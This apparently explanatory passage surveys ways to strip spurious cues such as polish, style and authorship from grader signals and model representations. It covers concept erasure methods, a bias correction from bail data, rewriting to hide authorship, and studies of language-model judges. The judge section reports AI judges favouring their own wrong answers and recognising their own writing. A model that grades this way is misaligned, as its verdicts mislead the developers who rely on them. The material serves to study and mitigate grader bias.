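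*LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name that needs only one step. It relies on an exact condition. Write R for the representation. No linear formula can predict polish better than a constant guess if and only if

E[R | polished] = E[R | plain]

The reason is that a linear formula's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average member, so if both groups have the same average, every linear formula gives them the same average output. ("Better" means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, including those usually used to train linear classifiers.) LEACE makes the smallest edit, measured by mean squared distance, that gives the groups the same average. To hide 18 parts of speech in a BERT representation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

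Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every plain answer, and either 1 or −1, equally often, for polished ones. The average is 0 in both groups, so the best straight-line prediction of polish from this number is the same for every answer. But the number's square is 0 for every plain answer and 1 for every polished one. Neural networks can learn such functions, so a student with more layers above the erased representation could recover the cue.

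*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of celebrities, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the cue to hide. After LEACE, small neural networks could still detect the hidden attribute in new photographs, with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 depending on the model that produced the representations. Among photographs with the same true task label, the comparison that matters for leakage, the classifiers kept more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

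Retraining can also bring back some of the bias. The LEACE researchers erased gender from representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The erasure reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations. A student that learns after the erasure is more like the refitted classifier than the original one.

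### Erasing nonlinear traces

Some newer methods also target nonlinear traces. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that after the best earlier methods were applied, classifiers could still detect an attribute 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. The paper's method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships, and it brought the tested classifiers close to guessing.

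Removing the attribute reduced task accuracy less for representations from more capable language models, which seem to keep the attribute and the task more separate. This is good news for developers with strong students. Accuracy fell more when the team skewed the data so that the attribute and the task label tended to go together, as polish and quality may do.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that nonlinear erasure removes the cue and nothing else when the erased representation is independent of the cue and a decoder given both can rebuild the original exactly. However, training may not fully meet these conditions, and the proof assumes that the cue is independent of all the other content. If the cue can be partly predicted from the other content, no method can both erase the cue fully and preserve everything else.

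There may also be no general solution. The LEACE paper conjectures that hiding a cue from every nonlinear reader, without damaging the rest of the representation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the cue in encrypted form. A student that could not decrypt the cue could not use it, so developers only need to hide it from the students they actually train. But this is harder when the student keeps adjusting its own representation than when it is a fixed classifier. The paper leaves open whether a network trained under an erasure constraint would learn to encode the cue nonlinearly.

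### Removing only the difference between equally good answers

An opening summary can be a sign of quality as well as polish, so a developer who removes the whole difference in summaries between polished and plain answers may also remove information about quality.

**Example: how much to subtract**

In this made-up example, 80% of polished answers are correct, compared with 40% of plain ones. Being correct raises the chance that an answer opens with a summary by 20 percentage points, and being polished raises it by 30. Overall, 66% of polished answers have a summary and 28% of plain ones do, a gap of 38 points. The developer records a 1 for each answer with a summary and a 0 for each answer without one, then subtracts a fixed amount from the value of every polished answer.

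| Type of answer | Average value for summaries | After subtracting 0.38 | After subtracting 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain, correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Polished, correct | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the full gap between polished and plain answers makes polished answers look worse than plain answers of the same quality, so a student that rewards summaries would penalise polish. Subtracting only the gap between polished and plain answers of equal quality removes the clue to polish, on average, and keeps the clue to quality.

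Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply this correction to the bail problem described earlier. In terms of polish, their method has three steps:

1. For each feature, fit the equation feature = constant + Γ × polish + ψ × true quality + remainder.
2. Subtract Γ × polish from the feature.
3. Train the model on the adjusted features.

Any linear model that uses the adjusted features makes the same average prediction for polished and plain answers of equal quality. This holds whatever weights the model learns, even from a grader's biased scores. A nonlinear model could still find other traces of polish, so Arnold and colleagues suggest measuring any average gap between the two kinds of answer in its final predictions and subtracting it.

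In the New York data, a conventional model predicted a risk of misconduct 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjustment removed this gap. The new model's mean squared error was also 12.1% lower because the model corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, but removing the racial gap slightly increased the error.

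**Why trusted outcomes are necessary**

The first step compares cases with the same true outcome, so somebody has to know the true outcome for some of them. The grader's scores cannot replace this knowledge. If a polished answer and a less polished one get the same score, the polished one may be worse, because part of its score may be a bonus for polish.

Trusted outcomes for a sample may be enough, because the method uses only averages, such as how strongly each feature correlates with true quality. Arnold and colleagues estimated these averages from the near-random assignment of judges, as in their earlier bail study. A developer could have experts check a random sample of answers, including ones the grader rejected. The sample could be much smaller than the student's training set, but it would need enough answers with each combination of polish and quality.

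**The same correction inside a model**

He and colleagues prove that the conflict in the summary example is general. If the cue and the truth are associated, a representation that keeps any linear signal of the truth can have equal averages for polished and plain answers overall or among answers of the same quality, but not both. A developer has to choose one, and LEACE equalises the overall averages.

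Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only among cases with the same true label. They compared the two methods on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
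| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

TC-LEACE preserved much more of the diagnosis than LEACE and hid the tube about equally well. Neither hid it completely. The tube figures come from whichever detected it better, a linear classifier or a neural network, but even the linear classifier reached 0.61 after LEACE and 0.62 after TC-LEACE. A third method, which subtracted the whole average difference between images with and without a tube, made the tube easier for neural networks to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. In the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for the most strongly related pairs.

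### Rewriting the text

Rewriting an answer can remove habits of wording that remain after a developer strips its formatting. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model read five samples of an author's work and describe the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by the same author to suppress these traits. Classifiers trained on the original texts became much worse at identifying the author, with F1 falling from 0.66 to 0.26 for blog posts by ten authors and from 0.77 to 0.21 for reviews by nine.

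A student trains on the rewritten texts, so a fairer test uses a classifier trained on them too. When Khan and colleagues retrained their classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 was 0.35, still well above guessing among nine authors. They suggest that the classifiers also rely on content, which the rewriting is meant to preserve.

Repeated rewriting removes more. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, extracted research problems from 846 computer-science papers and had language models propose their own solutions. They then had the human and machine ideas summarised in the same way and paraphrased in four further rounds. Between the first stage and the fifth, classifiers became on average 25.4% worse at telling the two sources apart. The best classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.63, where guessing would give about 0.5. Rewriting the ideas in simple language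 for non-experts hid their source best. All the classifiers were fairly small, so a current model might detect more.

How much rewriting helps a student depends on how much of the original answer's quality it preserves. A simplified summary may leave out the detail that makes an idea unworkable. A rewriter might also correct a mistake, and the student would then see a correct answer with the low score the grader gave the original.

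### When a judge agrees with itself

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether rewriting answers reduces language-model judges' known bias towards their own answers. The cue here is the answer's source, which the judge is not told.

Mahbub and Feng used five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, and the 2,086 validation questions of QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. The models then acted as judges, picking the better of two answers with access to the passage. Mahbub and Feng asked for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and dropped any verdict that changed. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

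The researchers call a case harmful when the judge's own answer is the wrong one. Stronger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell further in harmful cases. DeepSeek-V3's own verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, but its true rate was 66%. In a separate prompt, they asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. In harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63.

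**Swapping two words**

Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their answers less often and chose the correct answer more often in harmful cases. Thirty human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The judges also reacted much less to the same kind of change when neither answer was their own, so lower quality is unlikely to explain the result.

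In harmful cases, the accuracy of four additional judges rose modestly, by 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Across all cases, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

**Giving both answers the same style**

Next, the researchers had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to fall further. Instead, judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more.

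Mahbub and Feng conclude that shared belief had replaced style as the signal. Two answers that sound alike still differ in what they claim, and the judge picks the one it agrees with. Another possible explanation is that a judge may weaken an argument when it paraphrases a view it rejects. The human quality check covered the synonym swaps, so it does not rule this out.

To compare the two signals, the researchers swapped the reasons, so that the judge's chosen option came with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with one written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the competitor's correct option, which suggests that familiar writing could outweigh their original choice. The two weaker models became more likely to pick their own wrong option. Style and belief therefore both matter, and their relative weight depends on the model.

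These judges were prompted and not trained on a grader's labels, so the experiment is more direct evidence about graders than about students. It does not show that a student would switch from style to content in the same way. It fits the earlier finding by Goel and colleagues that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. Rewording an answer cannot hide what it claims. Mahbub and Feng argue that removing the bias completely is impossible, because a judge would have to decide without relying on its own beliefs about what is correct.

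### When removal is feasible

Removing a proxy is most feasible when it and the answer's quality show up in separate features of the text. Formatting is a fairly good candidate, because a third model can rewrite every answer in one plain style while preserving the argument. The developer can then repeat the earlier classifier test for polish on the rewritten answers. A second check, on answers with trusted labels, would show whether the rewriting has made quality harder to judge.

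Even if polished answers tend to be better, the developer can remove the part of the difference that quality does not explain. This requires a record of the cue and a sample of trusted outcomes. The guarantees so far cover only linear models. A more flexible student may find what remains, so the developer would still need to test for it.

A cue can't feasibly be removed when it is part of what the student has to judge, such as an answer's topic or claims. Style can also be inseparable from the task. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had a language model paraphrase tweets in the style of 250 users. When the model was given a user's real posts, AI judges preferred its version to the human-written one about half the time. That fell to 13% when the posts were stripped of personal details and stylistic habits, although they kept about 95% of their meaning.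 If a grader overrates polish in a task where clear presentation is part of the quality, removing all polish would also remove some of what the student is supposed to learn.
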